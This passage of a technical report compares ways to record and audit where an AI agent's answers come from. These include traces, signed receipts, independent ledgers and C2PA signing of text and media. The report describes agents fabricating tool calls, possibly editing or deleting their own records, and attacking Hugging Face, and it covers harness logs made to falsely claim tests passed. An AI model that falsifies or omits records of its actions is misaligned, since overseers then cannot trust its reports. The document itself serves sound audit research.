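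Other proposals change who signs the receipt or what it covers. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives a call attests to it. An Internet-Draft, *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (2026), proposes receipts for the decision to allow or refuse a call, with public-key signatures that an outsider can check offline. For the delay query, such a receipt would prove that the assistant had permission to read the table, but it wouldn't contain the 9 or the 4.

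### Traces joined by call identifiers

The alternative is to keep source information out of the model's context. The OpenTelemetry standard divides a run into timed records called spans, with one for the model's request and another for the query. MCP reserves places in `_meta` for OpenTelemetry's trace identifiers, so the connector's own spans can join the same trace. These identifiers pass between programs without needing to enter the model's context. MCP's maintainers have finalized this convention, so the protocol is further along with separate records than with attribution fields.

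In an example from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, a request for the weather in Paris and the reply "rainy, 57°F" have the same call identifier. The reply has no source field, so a reader finds the tool's name by following the identifier back to the request.

Recording the text of the messages is opt-in, so a standard trace of the shipping assistant would show that the query ran, when it ran and how long it took, but not that the row contained a 9. This default is poor for an audit, but it makes sense for a format that engineers use to monitor live systems, since customers' questions may be confidential and long conversations take up a lot of storage.

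If the firm does record content, it has to decide where to store it. Greptime (2026) explains that earlier conventions produced a separate event for every message, so long conversations generated many small records that were hard to search. The text can now go on the span or in a single event covering the whole model call. The firm could also keep the row in a separate store, as the flight recorder does with its payloads, and record only the row's address and hash in the trace.

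OpenTelemetry still gives the status of these conventions as "Development", and every release from 1.37 to 1.41 changed them. One of those releases renamed the field for the model's provider, so a search for the new name would miss older traces. An auditor investigating a five-year-old complaint will need to know which version the firm was using, though one investigating a month-old complaint can probably manage without it.

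### Tracing an answer through a graph

A trace mainly records timing. PROV-AGENT, which extends W3C's provenance model to AI agents, turns the same events into a graph searchable in either direction. When a developer marks an MCP tool for recording, the software adds each execution to the graph with its inputs and outputs and links it to the recorded prompts and responses.

Souza and colleagues demonstrated provenance tracing on a workflow modelled on a metal 3D printer. An agent chooses the settings for each layer from simulation scores, and each decision influences the next, so one invented number could spoil the rest of the part. If the decision for layer 2 looks odd, a researcher can trace it back to the prompt, the response and the sensor data, and forward to the later layers it affected, which is more than a plain log offers. But they call their evaluation preliminary and report no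 figures for how often such a search finds the fault.

For the Rotterdam sentence, the graph would lead from the answer to the model call, then to the prompt, and then to the query that produced the row. It would lead to the strike notice in the same way, since that was in the same prompt. Wang and colleagues point out that relations such as "supports" and "contradicts" depend on comparing the content of the evidence with that of the claim, which W3C's vocabulary doesn't cover. The graph can narrow the auditor's search to two sources, but it can't show that one of them contradicts the answer.

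### Binding the sentence to the row

A hash of the row will never match the sentence, because the model has rewritten it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, get around this by hashing the two separately and then tying the hashes together. Leaving out a fixed label at the start, their combined hash is

$$D = H(d_{\text{run}} \parallel h_{\text{claim}} \parallel p \parallel h_{\text{sources}} \parallel h_{\text{manifest}})$$

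Here $d_{\text{run}}$ is a hash of the run's events in order, up to and including the answer, and $h_{\text{claim}}$ is a hash of the sentence. The value $p$ is the sentence's position, for example characters 0 to 40 of the final answer. The last two terms are hashes of the references to the source passages and of the manifest (the details that identify the run and its document collection).

The combination prevents mix-ups that would pass separate checks. Suppose somebody at the firm attaches yesterday's citation to today's answer. The citation is genuine and so is today's trace, so each passes on its own. Hu and colleagues made swaps of this kind and measured how often different records exposed a transplanted claim:

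| Record | Transplanted claims caught |
|---|---|
| Citation and a separate trace | 18% |
| The same, with a shared run identifier | 23% |
| Combined hash | 99% |

The combined hash caught 1,275 of 1,280 swaps of all kinds. That isn't very surprising, since the researchers chose swaps that change something the hash covers. The low score for the shared run identifier is more useful, because many firms would assume that an identifier is enough. The routine checks take only about two milliseconds per run.

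The design relies on an honest recorder, and an intact receipt says nothing about whether the row supports the sentence. Hu and colleagues treat support as a separate check. Their simplest rule accepts a claim if the source contains at least half of its words, ignoring words of one character. For "The average wait at Rotterdam is 4 days", that leaves seven words, four of which are in the row:

$$\frac{|\{\text{average, wait, Rotterdam, days}\}|}{|\{\text{the, average, wait, at, Rotterdam, is, days}\}|} = \frac{4}{7} \approx 57\%$$

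The rule accepts the false sentence. It would give the correct sentence exactly the same score, because it ignores single digits.

On 384 pairs of claims and passages that people had judged, the word rule accepted 32 percent of the unsupported claims, while a stricter check that also looks for conflicting numbers and names accepted 7 percent. On kinds of wording that the researchers had held back, the stricter check accepted 9 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for a language model acting as judge. It might still miss the Rotterdam mistake, because the 4 does appear in the row, next to the wrong word.

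Hu and colleagues also tried the receipts with a working agent. Without receipts, the agent accepted 29 percent of unsupported claims. Adding receipts for the final answer reduced this only to 25 percent, while a version that also used the stricter check reduced it to 6 percent. The agent completed 71 to 73 percent of its tasks in every version. Most of the improvement in accuracy evidently comes from comparing the contents, and the receipt ensures that the checker compares the right pair.

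### One sentence under each option

The table shows what each kind of record would contain for the Rotterdam sentence, and whether the auditor could find the mistake from it.

| Option | Record for the sentence | Does it reveal the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| MCP source field | Server "port-delays", row 8812, attached to the result | Only if someone saves the result and links it to the answer |
| Citation by the model | "Delays table, row 8812", next to the sentence | Only if the row still exists unchanged |
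| NabaOS receipt | The tool, the time, two hashes and the facts 9 and 4 | Yes, if the check compares the same field |
| Trace without content | call_31 ran at 09:13 and succeeded | No |
| Trace with a reference | The same, plus the stored row's address and hash | Yes, if the store still has the row |
| PROV-AGENT graph | Answer, model call, prompt, then both the row and the strike notice | Yes, once the auditor reads both sources |
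| Combined hash | Characters 0 to 40, the row's exact text and the run's hash | Yes, once someone compares the two texts |

Keeping the row itself matters more than the choice of format, because the auditor can't recover the 9 from a hash. The firm would probably do best to have the harness save each result with a receipt, in a log like the hash-chained one described earlier, and give the model a short label to cite. Software could then look up each label and compare the sentence citing it with the stored row before the customer sees the sentence.

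Identifiers outside the model's reach are harder to lose or fake, as supporters of separate records say. If the harness recorded every call, these identifiers show what it gave the model, but not what the model relied on. In this example, the number 4 fairly clearly came from the median column. But if the strike notice had also mentioned "delays of four days", the auditor couldn't have told from any of these records which source the number came from.

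Running the model again without one of the sources may not show which source the answer came from either. The same prompt can produce different answers, so the auditor would need several runs. If the answer is still four days, either source may have been enough by itself. A month after the complaint, the provider may no longer offer the model version that wrote the sentence.

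## Whether an unaltered record is also true and complete

The records that could expose the Rotterdam mistake all depend on the harness having written down what happened. Hashes and signatures establish integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the record since the harness wrote it, but they can't confirm that the harness recorded what happened. An auditor also needs completeness, meaning that the record includes every event it should, and truth, meaning that each entry matches what happened. A record can have integrity and still be incomplete or false. Conversely, an engineer who corrects a mistyped port code in last week's log makes the log more accurate but destroys its integrity.

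Suppose the assistant queried the delay table twice, got 9 days the first time and 4 the second, and the harness logged only the second query. The hash chain would still verify. The auditor wouldn't find a gap in the numbering either, because the harness numbers the entries as it writes them.

A signed manifest has the same weakness. If the firm lists the second set of figures as an input to the chart and leaves out the first, a validator will check only the listed input and won't detect the missing one. It will also accept false statements, as the BBC's dubbed video showed. Moving the record between the log and the file doesn't help with either problem.

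### Gaps in ordinary records

Records can be incomplete without anyone intending it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for coding agents. SWE-agent can handle only one tool call at a time. If the model's reply contains several, SWE-agent rejects it and prompts the model to retry with one, but it doesn't save the rejected reply or the rejection, so the saved record still looks complete and orderly.

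OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent 412 tool calls in 28 runs, and 37 of them (9 percent) were missing from the saved records. The gaps affected 19 runs. Of the missing calls, 21 came from replies with several calls, 14 had an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and 2 remain unexplained.

Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records from five harnesses with an account kept outside the harness. They found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of which came from SWE-agent. A reader who has only the record can't tell whether it is misleading.

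The same team audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind. The other three kept append-only logs, one with a checksum, but the harness was the only writer in these frameworks, as in the other thirteen.

A language model read each framework three times and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and gave partial credit on the last. People did not re-check these verdicts, but they re-checked 33 of the audit's others and agreed with 26, just short of the team's 80 percent minimum. The audit also leaves out products without public source code, such as Claude Code, and four of the sixteen projects were nearly dormant. Still, careless reading probably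 doesn't explain why two models separately found no such record anywhere.

### A false record with a valid hash chain

Dai and colleagues then gave another harness, aider, a hash chain over its own record and made it falsify that record in 28 runs. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In the other 14, it added a sentence the model had never written, claiming that the whole test suite had passed. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, as it was bound to, because a chain hashes whatever the harness gives it.

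### What readers notice

To test whether a careful reader could spot a false record, Dai and colleagues ran each of five harnesses twice on fourteen coding tasks, with a limit of seven minutes per run. Eight tasks re-create faults from production incidents, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs. These 140 runs used Claude Sonnet 5. The team later repeated all of them with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and repeated the 84 runs from three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5.

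Three models and a panel of people read the records from the first set. They had to name the fault the agent was fixing and quote the passages that supported their answer. The models also marked which of those passages had support beyond the agent's own words, such as a tool's output, and a mechanical rule checked these labels.

For another test, the researchers copied 115 records and removed, changed or added one item in each copy. They revised their alteration script five times, until Sonnet 5 could no longer reliably pick out the altered copy when shown both versions side by side. Readers then saw one version at a time.

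| Reader | Names the fault | Evidence it calls supported | Evidence the rule finds supported | Altered records it calls altered | Clean records it calls altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 tasks | Not measured | Not measured | 37% | 10% |

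The records were clearly informative, since the models named the fault in at most 17 percent of runs when given only the final code. But all three models overrated their evidence. Gemini caught the most alterations, largely because it tended to flag records whether or not they had been altered. Sonnet 5 was the most consistent but still missed half of the alterations. Its scores are less certain because the same model had carried out the runs and was used to test the alteration script.

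Omissions were especially hard to detect, because a clean omission doesn't contradict anything else in the record. Dai and colleagues asked Sonnet 5 directly whether the aider records were faithful. It doubted 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. It doubted all 14 with the invented sentence, probably because that sentence reported a test run and the record contained no test output.

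### A ledger outside the harness

It helped to have a party outside the agent and its harness keep its own record of the same events. Every harness has to call a model and act on its surroundings, so Dai and colleagues recorded both. A logging proxy between the harness and the model copied each request and reply, and the sandbox logged which processes started and which files changed. The harness couldn't write to this record.

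A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record, message by message. If $L$ is the set of messages in the ledger and $R$ the set in the record, then

$$\text{left out} = L \setminus R, \qquad \text{added or changed} = R \setminus L$$

where $L \setminus R$ means everything in $L$ that is not in $R$. In the Rotterdam example, the unlogged first query would be in $L$ but not in $R$. If somebody at the firm changed the 9 in the logged row to a 4, the altered row would be in $R$ but not in $L$.

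The program looks for exact matches and doesn't interpret anything. This seems to have been the right choice, because just giving the ledger to the model readers didn't help them name the fault.

| Test | Alterations reported | Clean records flagged as containing false entries |
|---|---|---|
| Aider made to write falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Records used to develop the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
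| Held-out records, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exemptions named beforehand |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, the other two harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The result of 64 out of 66 is the most convincing, because the researchers had committed every rule to their repository before the first of those runs. A very lenient check would also raise few false alarms, so they compared 199 clean records with ledgers from the wrong task, and the check flagged all 199.

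The figure for the other two harnesses is less certain. The scoring script the team had registered in advance couldn't decode one harness's database and found only 3 of 8 omissions there. The team decoded the database afterwards and found all 8. Without that correction, the total would be 47 of 56.

The last column leaves out the half of the comparison that looks for omissions. That half flagged 15 of the 84 clean records, all from SWE-agent and all actually missing tool calls. It also flagged 6 clean records from cline, another coding harness, which had shortened long files when storing them. An auditor would have to check those 6 records and would find nothing wrong.

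### Exemptions and misses

A harness legitimately writes some text that never passes between it and the model, so the check needs exemptions. The last tool output of a run, for example, arrives after the model's final turn. The researchers defined each exemption by the record's structure rather than its wording, because a forger could copy exempt wording. On the held-out records, the exemptions they had named beforehand left 37 clean records flagged, and they added more after reading those records. That weakens the held-out result but not the result on the 84 GPT-5.5 runs.

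Exemptions can also let alterations go undetected. One of the two alterations missed in those 84 runs changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a final tool output. In a later run, the check missed a similar change because it exempted outputs that cline had shortened. The check also doesn't cover the prompts that the harness writes, because nobody else witnesses them.

To test the check against a determined forger, Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and had it add one false entry to each of 100 records. The check caught all 65 entries with new wording but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record, because it tested only whether the sentence had ever occurred. The equivalent in the shipping firm's log would be copying the duty manager's real approval of one container next to another. A stricter rule, which lets each message in the ledger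 account for only one entry, caught all 50 attempts in the second round but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean cline records.

A harness can also give the model false results. In 14 runs, the researchers set up a program to replace a failing test result with a passing one before it reached the model or the record. The proxy copied the false result because that was what the model saw. Only 11 of the runs had a failing result to replace. The exit code that the sandbox logged for the test revealed the substitution in all 11, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs. In two runs the fault remained unfixed. Sonnet 5 judged both correctly from the record alone, but when it was also given the ledger, it wrongly concluded that the agent had fixed them. Two runs are too few to prove much, but they suggest that a second record is not automatically more reliable.

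In the Rotterdam query, if the connector turned the 9 into a 4 before the row reached the harness, a proxy on the model's side would record the 4, though the database's own log might show the 9. Neither record would show how long the ships actually waited.

The ledger itself uses few resources. It delays each model call by about a millisecond, and the data it must hold is 1.08 times the size of the harness's record. The team's version took up 2.78 times the size of that record because it also stored repeated copies of files. The bigger uncertainty is whether the results carry over from short coding tasks, run by a single research team, to agents that work for days across several companies.

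### Three verdicts on a claim

An auditor can compare two records to find what one of them lacks, but the firm's customers are more likely to hear a broader claim, such as "a person approves every rebooking". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" cannot be checked because it leaves these out.

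The approach comes from assurance work, in which an accountant must confirm that suitable criteria and obtainable evidence exist before accepting the job. For a claim that every action met a policy, Zhao allows three verdicts:

- **Contradicted** means that the records establish at least one violation by an action the claim covers. If the violation is something missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
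- **Supported** means that there is evidence that the records captured every action the claim covers, and each of those actions complied.
- **Undecidable** applies in all other cases, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

### The email case

In Zhao's worked example, a firm uses an agent to summarise documents and email them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao narrows this to a claim an auditor can check: every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, the firm's authorisation server must first have issued a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved it.

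Three logs are relevant to the claim. The agent writes one, the authorisation server records grants in another, and the mail gateway, which handles every outgoing email, records deliveries in the third.

| State of the evidence | What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | Claim undecidable |
| B | Three logs that agree on the recipient, the attachment and a prior approval of one email | This email complied |
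| C | A confirmation in the chat window and a delivery, but no grant in a complete server log | Claim contradicted |
| D | An email with no grant in the surviving records, and a server log lost for that hour | This email undecidable |
| E | A valid signed log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | Fourth email undecidable |

State C is enough to reject the claim. Somebody apparently clicked a confirmation button, but the policy requires a grant, and under the AIMS draft a click doesn't authorise anything without one. The verdict doesn't establish what the user intended or who is legally responsible.

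State C also depends on State D. The auditor can treat the missing grant as a violation only if the server's log is complete for every period when somebody could have issued the grant. If somebody could have issued it during the lost hour, the contradiction becomes undecidable too. Zhao states the completeness condition, but an auditor in a hurry could easily overlook it.

State E shows the difference between integrity and completeness most clearly. The agent's log is signed and its hash chain verifies, but it lacks an email that the gateway delivered. The agent may have sent the email outside the logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each message, the auditor could probably tell which of these happened.

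Zhao made up these records for teaching and hasn't tested the method. A fair test would plant violations in complete records, delete some of the evidence, and count how often auditors reached the right verdict, including "undecidable".

### Why a log with one writer can't support the claim

Zhao also gives a proof that an auditor who has only the agent's own log can never reach "supported". Imagine two possible versions of March. In the first, $w_1$, the agent sent emails a and b, both with valid grants. In the second, $w_2$, it also sent email c without a grant and left it out of the log. If $r(w)$ is everything the auditor can read in version $w$, and $f$ is the rule that turns records into a verdict, then

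$$r(w_1) = r(w_2) \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(r(w_1)) = f(r(w_2))$$

The verdict has to be the same in both versions. "Supported" would be wrong in the second and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a rule that never makes mistakes has to return "undecidable". Signatures and anchoring don't change this, because omitting the email alters none of the entries that the agent signed or the firm anchored.

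The argument applies equally to a manifest. If the firm claims that its manifest lists everything that went into the chart, the auditor can imagine a case in which the firm used another source and didn't list it. The signed file could be identical in both cases.

The proof's most important assumption is that the audited party can leave out a violation without changing any independent record that the auditor reads. If every email has to pass through a gateway whose records the auditor can consult, that assumption is false and the proof does not apply. The result therefore covers only logs that the auditor cannot compare with an independent record.

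The proof also requires the auditor's rule never to be wrong. Real auditors work with samples and accept a small risk of error, which Zhao leaves aside. An auditor who had inspected the harness's code might still reasonably conclude that omissions were unlikely. The proof shows that this confidence has to come from the inspection, since the log would look the same whether or not anything had been omitted.

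Zhao's model also assumes that the audited party never invents an action. The falsified aider runs show that a harness can invent entries, but dropping the assumption doesn't make a log on its own more reliable, because it only adds ways for the log to be wrong. The assumption matters more for "contradicted". In State C, the agent's own entry is the evidence that the agent, not a person using its account, sent the email. A firm has little reason to forge evidence against itself, so the assumption seems safe enough in that case.

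Finally, independent writers must be accurate and outside the audited party's control, and an approval under a person's account must come from that person. A shared password is enough to undermine the second assumption. The impossibility result doesn't depend on either assumption, but a finding like the one in State B does.

### Who could be the second writer

A gateway is the most direct answer to Zhao's proof, as long as no action can get around it. Dai and colleagues enforced this in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs by confining each harness to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded. A company would find this harder if its agent also had a browser and a command line. The shipping line's booking system is a natural gateway for the shipping firm's rebookings, because a container can't change ships without it.

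Independence is a matter of degree, though. In Zhao's case, the identity team exports the grant log and the IT department exports the delivery log, but both work for the firm whose claim is in question. That arrangement should catch a faulty agent or a careless team, but it would give much less assurance to a customer who suspects the firm's management.

The model provider is further removed, and it may already store a copy of every call. Dai and colleagues retrieved OpenAI's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and each matched their ledger byte for byte. This is a strong result for a record that takes the operator almost no work. OpenAI's record was less complete for the two harnesses the team tested later, which receive replies as a stream. It returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls for one and 234 of 316 for the other.

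The provider also receives only what the harness sends it, so it would have stored the fake test results with nothing to show that they were fake. Providers can also lose records. OpenAI (2026) reported that a missing setting had caused its developer platform to drop some audit log events in February, and that it found out only when a customer complained. A provider's log evidently needs a second record too, although the dropped events were not the stored calls that Dai and colleagues used.

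Sometimes the provider is the party under investigation, as OpenAI was after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) relied on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board, all supplied by OpenAI. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, and they had to estimate when individual actions happened because the transcripts didn't record the times. They believe they had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. They found fake tool calls in about 7 percent of the transcripts and couldn't rule out that agents had edited or deleted other records. Hugging Face made its own reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), by matching the agents' logs on a code sandbox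 with its own platform logs. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions, which are only those the company could recover. When Hugging Face published its first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it could not yet say whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data.

Attested hardware can make an operator's own gateway more trustworthy. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement that identifies the exact program. If the shipping firm ran its logging proxy there, an outsider could confirm that the published code was writing the ledger, even though the firm owned the machine. This would reduce the need to trust the operator, the one party that Dai and colleagues otherwise have to trust. For agent records, it remains largely a proposal. The audit by Dai and colleagues would have credited an attested log that an outsider could check against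 an independent source, but none of the sixteen frameworks had one.

An attestation verifies the proxy's program, but not the events the proxy records. The firm could still send a rebooking by another route, feed the proxy a false result, or switch it off for an hour. An attested proxy therefore needs the same enforced single exit as an ordinary one. Outsiders also have to trust the chip's maker, and the attack on Android phones showed that secure hardware will sign fabricated content for someone who controls the rest of the device. For rebookings, the firm would probably do better to ask the shipping line for its log.

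## Whether one record can cover text, images, audio and video

The shipping assistant's answer contained a paragraph, a chart and a spoken summary. The chart is the easiest to sign, because a PNG is a single finished file with room for extra data. The other media are harder to handle because people copy text in fragments, messaging apps compress speech, and a broadcaster has to sign a live stream before it is complete.

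C2PA distinguishes two kinds of altered copy. A rendition has the same content in another technical form, such as a video re-encoded for a smaller screen. A derived asset has different content, such as a shortened audio recording. The customer would probably care much more about a missing sentence than about slightly worse sound, but either change alters the bytes, so the hash no longer matches.

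### Three ways to sign text

C2PA's standard did not cover plain text until version 2.3, so the firm's paragraph no longer needs a companion file. Version 2.4 offers three methods for text, and Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* implements them. Encypher sells signing services and says it wrote C2PA's text specification.

| Method | Where the manifest goes | Typical use | Space for a 10,000-byte manifest |
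|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | After the last visible character | Plain text that people copy and paste | About 39,000 bytes |
| Delimited block | In a comment or header, between a "begin" and an "end" marker | Source code, Markdown, XML | About 13,000 bytes, or just a web address |
| HTML elements | In the page's head, as a script or link element | Web pages | About 13,000 bytes, or just a web address |

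The second and third methods can store the manifest as ordinary letters and digits, which makes it a third larger. If the firm offered the answer as a Markdown file, a delimited block might look like this:

```html
<!-- -----BEGIN C2PA MANIFEST----- https://example.com/answer-884.c2pa -----END C2PA MANIFEST----- -->
The average wait at Rotterdam is 4 days.
```

Software that displays Markdown normally hides the comment. According to the documentation for *c2pa-structured-text 0.1.1*, a software library for this method, the block also works in WebVTT caption files, so the firm could sign a video's subtitles separately from the video. The method hashes the file's raw bytes, so the hash will no longer match if a program tidies a source file's indentation.

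In HTML, the manifest is in the page's head and applies to the whole page. If the customer copies the paragraph from her browser, the manifest isn't copied with it. The page's code usually contains only the chart's address, and somebody could replace the picture at that address without changing the page's hash, so the chart still needs its own manifest.

### Ten thousand invisible characters

The first method is the only one designed for copying and pasting. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026), a background paper for Unicode's technical committee, describes C2PA's scheme as a simple conversion of each byte into a variation selector, an invisible character that normally tells software which variant of the preceding character to draw. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has 256 variation selectors, one for each possible byte value.

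Encypher gives the two ranges that the scheme uses. The first contains 16 selectors, which take up three bytes each in UTF-8, the usual encoding for text. The second contains 240 selectors of four bytes each. If the manifest's bytes are spread evenly over all 256 values, a manifest of 10,000 bytes becomes

$$10{,}000 \times \frac{16 \times 3 + 240 \times 4}{256} = 39{,}375 \text{ bytes}$$

A marker and a short header add less than 100 bytes. The sentence about Rotterdam is 40 characters long, so its invisible part would take up nearly a thousand times as much space as the visible part. A web form that accepts 5,000 characters would reject the message or cut it off, and the customer would not know why.

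Encypher says that the characters persist through copying and pasting. That is plausible if both programs handle Unicode properly, but the manifest follows the last visible character, so the result depends on which part of the text the customer copies. If she copies only the first of three sentences, the copy lacks the manifest. If she copies only the last, the copy probably includes it, but the manifest's hash covers all three sentences, so her colleague's software would report a mismatch even though nobody had altered the copied sentence.

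Encypher's validator also treats more than one manifest in a text as an error, so an email fails the check if the customer pastes two signed answers into it, even though each answer would pass alone.

Small changes to the visible text can also make validation fail. According to WritersLogic's *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, another software library, the validator removes the invisible characters and then normalises the text before hashing it. Normalising treats "é" as a single character and "e" followed by a separate accent as the same thing, for example. It doesn't turn curly quotation marks back into straight ones, so the hash would no longer match if an email program had changed them.

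Anyone who wants to remove the manifest can retype the sentence or run a short script. Some programs also routinely delete invisible characters, because attackers can use them to hide instructions to AI models. A program might delete only some of them, and software reading the manifest could then decode the rest into the wrong bytes. WritersLogic added a checksum to catch this, but it isn't part of the standard, and other companies' software may not accept text that uses it.

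The people who maintain Unicode are unhappy with the scheme. Constable and Hadley say that it uses valid characters in a way the standard doesn't permit, though they accept that it is unlikely to interfere with searching or displaying text. However, Unicode once provided invisible tags for marking a text's language and later deprecated them, which is a discouraging precedent.

Committee members discussing the paper raised issues of fragility, security and conformance, and recommended a formal liaison between the Unicode Consortium and C2PA. A follow-up proposal for Unicode 18.0 was to define misplaced invisible characters and any new behaviour they might need. If programs start to display misplaced selectors, thousands of boxes could appear at the end of a signed sentence.

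WritersLogic notes that C2PA recommends the invisible method only where no other is feasible. The invisible method could work well between two systems that the shipping firm controls, such as its chat window and its customer database, but the firm shouldn't rely on it for an email to a stranger.

### Watermarks in words and speech

A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words, with no added characters. In one common design, the software uses a secret key to select half of the possible next words as favoured and nudges the model towards them. Unmarked text should contain about 50 percent favoured words, while marked text might contain 75 percent.

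A detector with the key counts the favoured words, so it needs a reasonable amount of text. In an answer of 200 words, the chance of finding at least 150 favoured words by accident is less than one in a trillion. The sentence about Rotterdam has eight words. The chance that at least six of them are favoured by accident is

$$\frac{\binom{8}{6} + \binom{8}{7} + \binom{8}{8}}{2^8} = \frac{37}{256} \approx 14\%$$

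So about one unmarked sentence in seven would look just as suspicious. This simplified calculation probably overstates how detectable the watermark is, because a model that has to state a port and a number of days has few alternative words to choose from. An identifier for a stored record would need much more text than a yes-or-no mark, so a linked record looks impractical for short factual answers.

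An audio watermark consists of small changes to the sound that listeners shouldn't notice. Compression can remove these changes, since formats such as MP3 save space by discarding sounds that people can barely hear. An ordinary phone call also removes the highest and lowest frequencies. A good audio watermark therefore has to be in the part of the sound that carries speech but still be inaudible.

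The image tests described earlier don't show how often a watermark in speech survives compression. OpenAI's watermarks for audio and text are also too new for anyone to judge how well they work in practice. Until somebody has tested the watermarks on compressed speech, the shipping firm should treat an audio watermark as a useful backup, not as the basis of its record-keeping.

### Hashing a video in pieces

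Most video files consist of labelled boxes, one or more of which hold the pictures and sound. C2PA's hash covers both the contents of the boxes and the position of each top-level box in the file, so it no longer matches if anyone rearranges them. Inserting the manifest shifts everything after it, so the signing software can either reserve space first, as with a JPEG, or calculate the manifest's size in advance.

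One hash for the whole file would be enough for a short clip. With a long video, a single hash would force the viewer to download everything before checking any of it, which C2PA considers unreasonable. Software can therefore hash a video in pieces and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree, as the flight recorder did with log entries.

Suppose the firm publishes a 20-minute briefing on port delays in 200 pieces of six seconds each. The manifest can store any single row of the hash tree, and each piece comes with the hashes needed to connect it to that row.

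| Row stored in the manifest | Space in the manifest | Extra hashes with each piece | Total space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom row, 200 hashes | 6,400 bytes | None | 6,400 bytes |
| Three levels up, 25 hashes | 800 bytes | Up to 3 | About 20,000 bytes |
| Root, 1 hash | 32 bytes | Up to 8 | About 51,000 bytes |

The option in the bottom row takes the least space overall, but the viewer has to download all of it before the first picture can appear as verified. This hardly matters for a 20-minute video, but a service that offers long films might prefer a higher row.

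Streaming services usually keep several versions of a video at different qualities so that viewers with slow connections can still watch. Each version has different bytes and needs its own hashes, and a manifest can hold several hash trees. But if another platform downloads the briefing and re-encodes it, none of the 200 pieces will match their hashes.

The hashes treat pictures and sound only as data, so they would have matched on the BBC's Haiti video even though it was dubbed. A manifest can list the pictures and the soundtrack as separate components, each with its own history, but only if the editor's software records them separately.

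### Signing a stream before it ends

A live stream has no final file to hash, so the broadcaster signs it in short segments. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification introduced two methods for this. *Manifest Box Validation*, from the Streaming Video Technology Alliance (SVTA), an industry group, explains the simpler one. Each segment carries a complete manifest that includes the identifier of the previous segment's manifest, so the segments form a chain.

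The other method is called Verifiable Segment Info, and SVTA's *VSI/EMSG Validation* divides the check into two phases:

1. Before playback, the player receives an initialisation segment with the full manifest and one or more session keys, which are temporary keys for this stream. It checks the manifest and stores the keys.
2. For each later segment, it reads a small signed message and checks it with a session key. The message contains the segment's hash and its position in the sequence.

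In a demonstration by Kirk Haller, the player checks that the signature belongs to the current session, that the hash matches, and that no number is missing from the sequence. The last check detects genuine segments that someone has replayed or reordered. The player marks a failed segment on the screen but doesn't normally stop the video. That seems right, because a segment lost to a bad connection could also leave a gap in the sequence.

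Session keys save a lot of bandwidth. Unified Streaming's *When a Man-in-the-Middle tries crashing the live streaming party* (2026) reports an overhead of 0.56 percent in a proof of concept, while earlier work reported about 5 percent for full manifests on streams below 1.5 megabits per second. For an hour of video at 1.5 megabits per second (675 megabytes), those rates would add about 4 and 34 megabytes. The figures come from different studies, and Unified Streaming sells streaming software, but sending the manifest once instead of hundreds of times should greatly reduce the overhead.

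C2PA's two live methods work only with streams packaged in the box format described above, according to IBC's *Open Source C2PA live-streaming ingestion with WebRTC using Digitally Signed Content* (2026), the summary of a talk at a broadcasting trade show. They don't cover MPEG transport streams, which broadcasters use widely, or WebRTC, which browsers use for calls. The speakers propose putting the signatures directly into the compressed video. If the shipping assistant spoke to customers over a browser call, neither method would currently cover the conversation.

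### From the camera to the viewer

News footage is a hard test for embedded records because it passes through many systems. A camera signs a clip, an editor trims it, a producer adds captions, and the station converts it for broadcast, its website and social media. The software at each step has to read the existing manifest and add to it.

People interviewed for TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma* acknowledge that provenance records may not stay with a video. Sony signs video inside the camera and can add depth data as evidence that the scene was real. But its spokesperson said that provenance can disappear when somebody exports, converts, compresses or screen-records the material, or moves it to a system that doesn't support provenance data. Adobe's Premiere and Media Encoder can attach a manifest on export, but Adobe can't guarantee that the destination will accept it.

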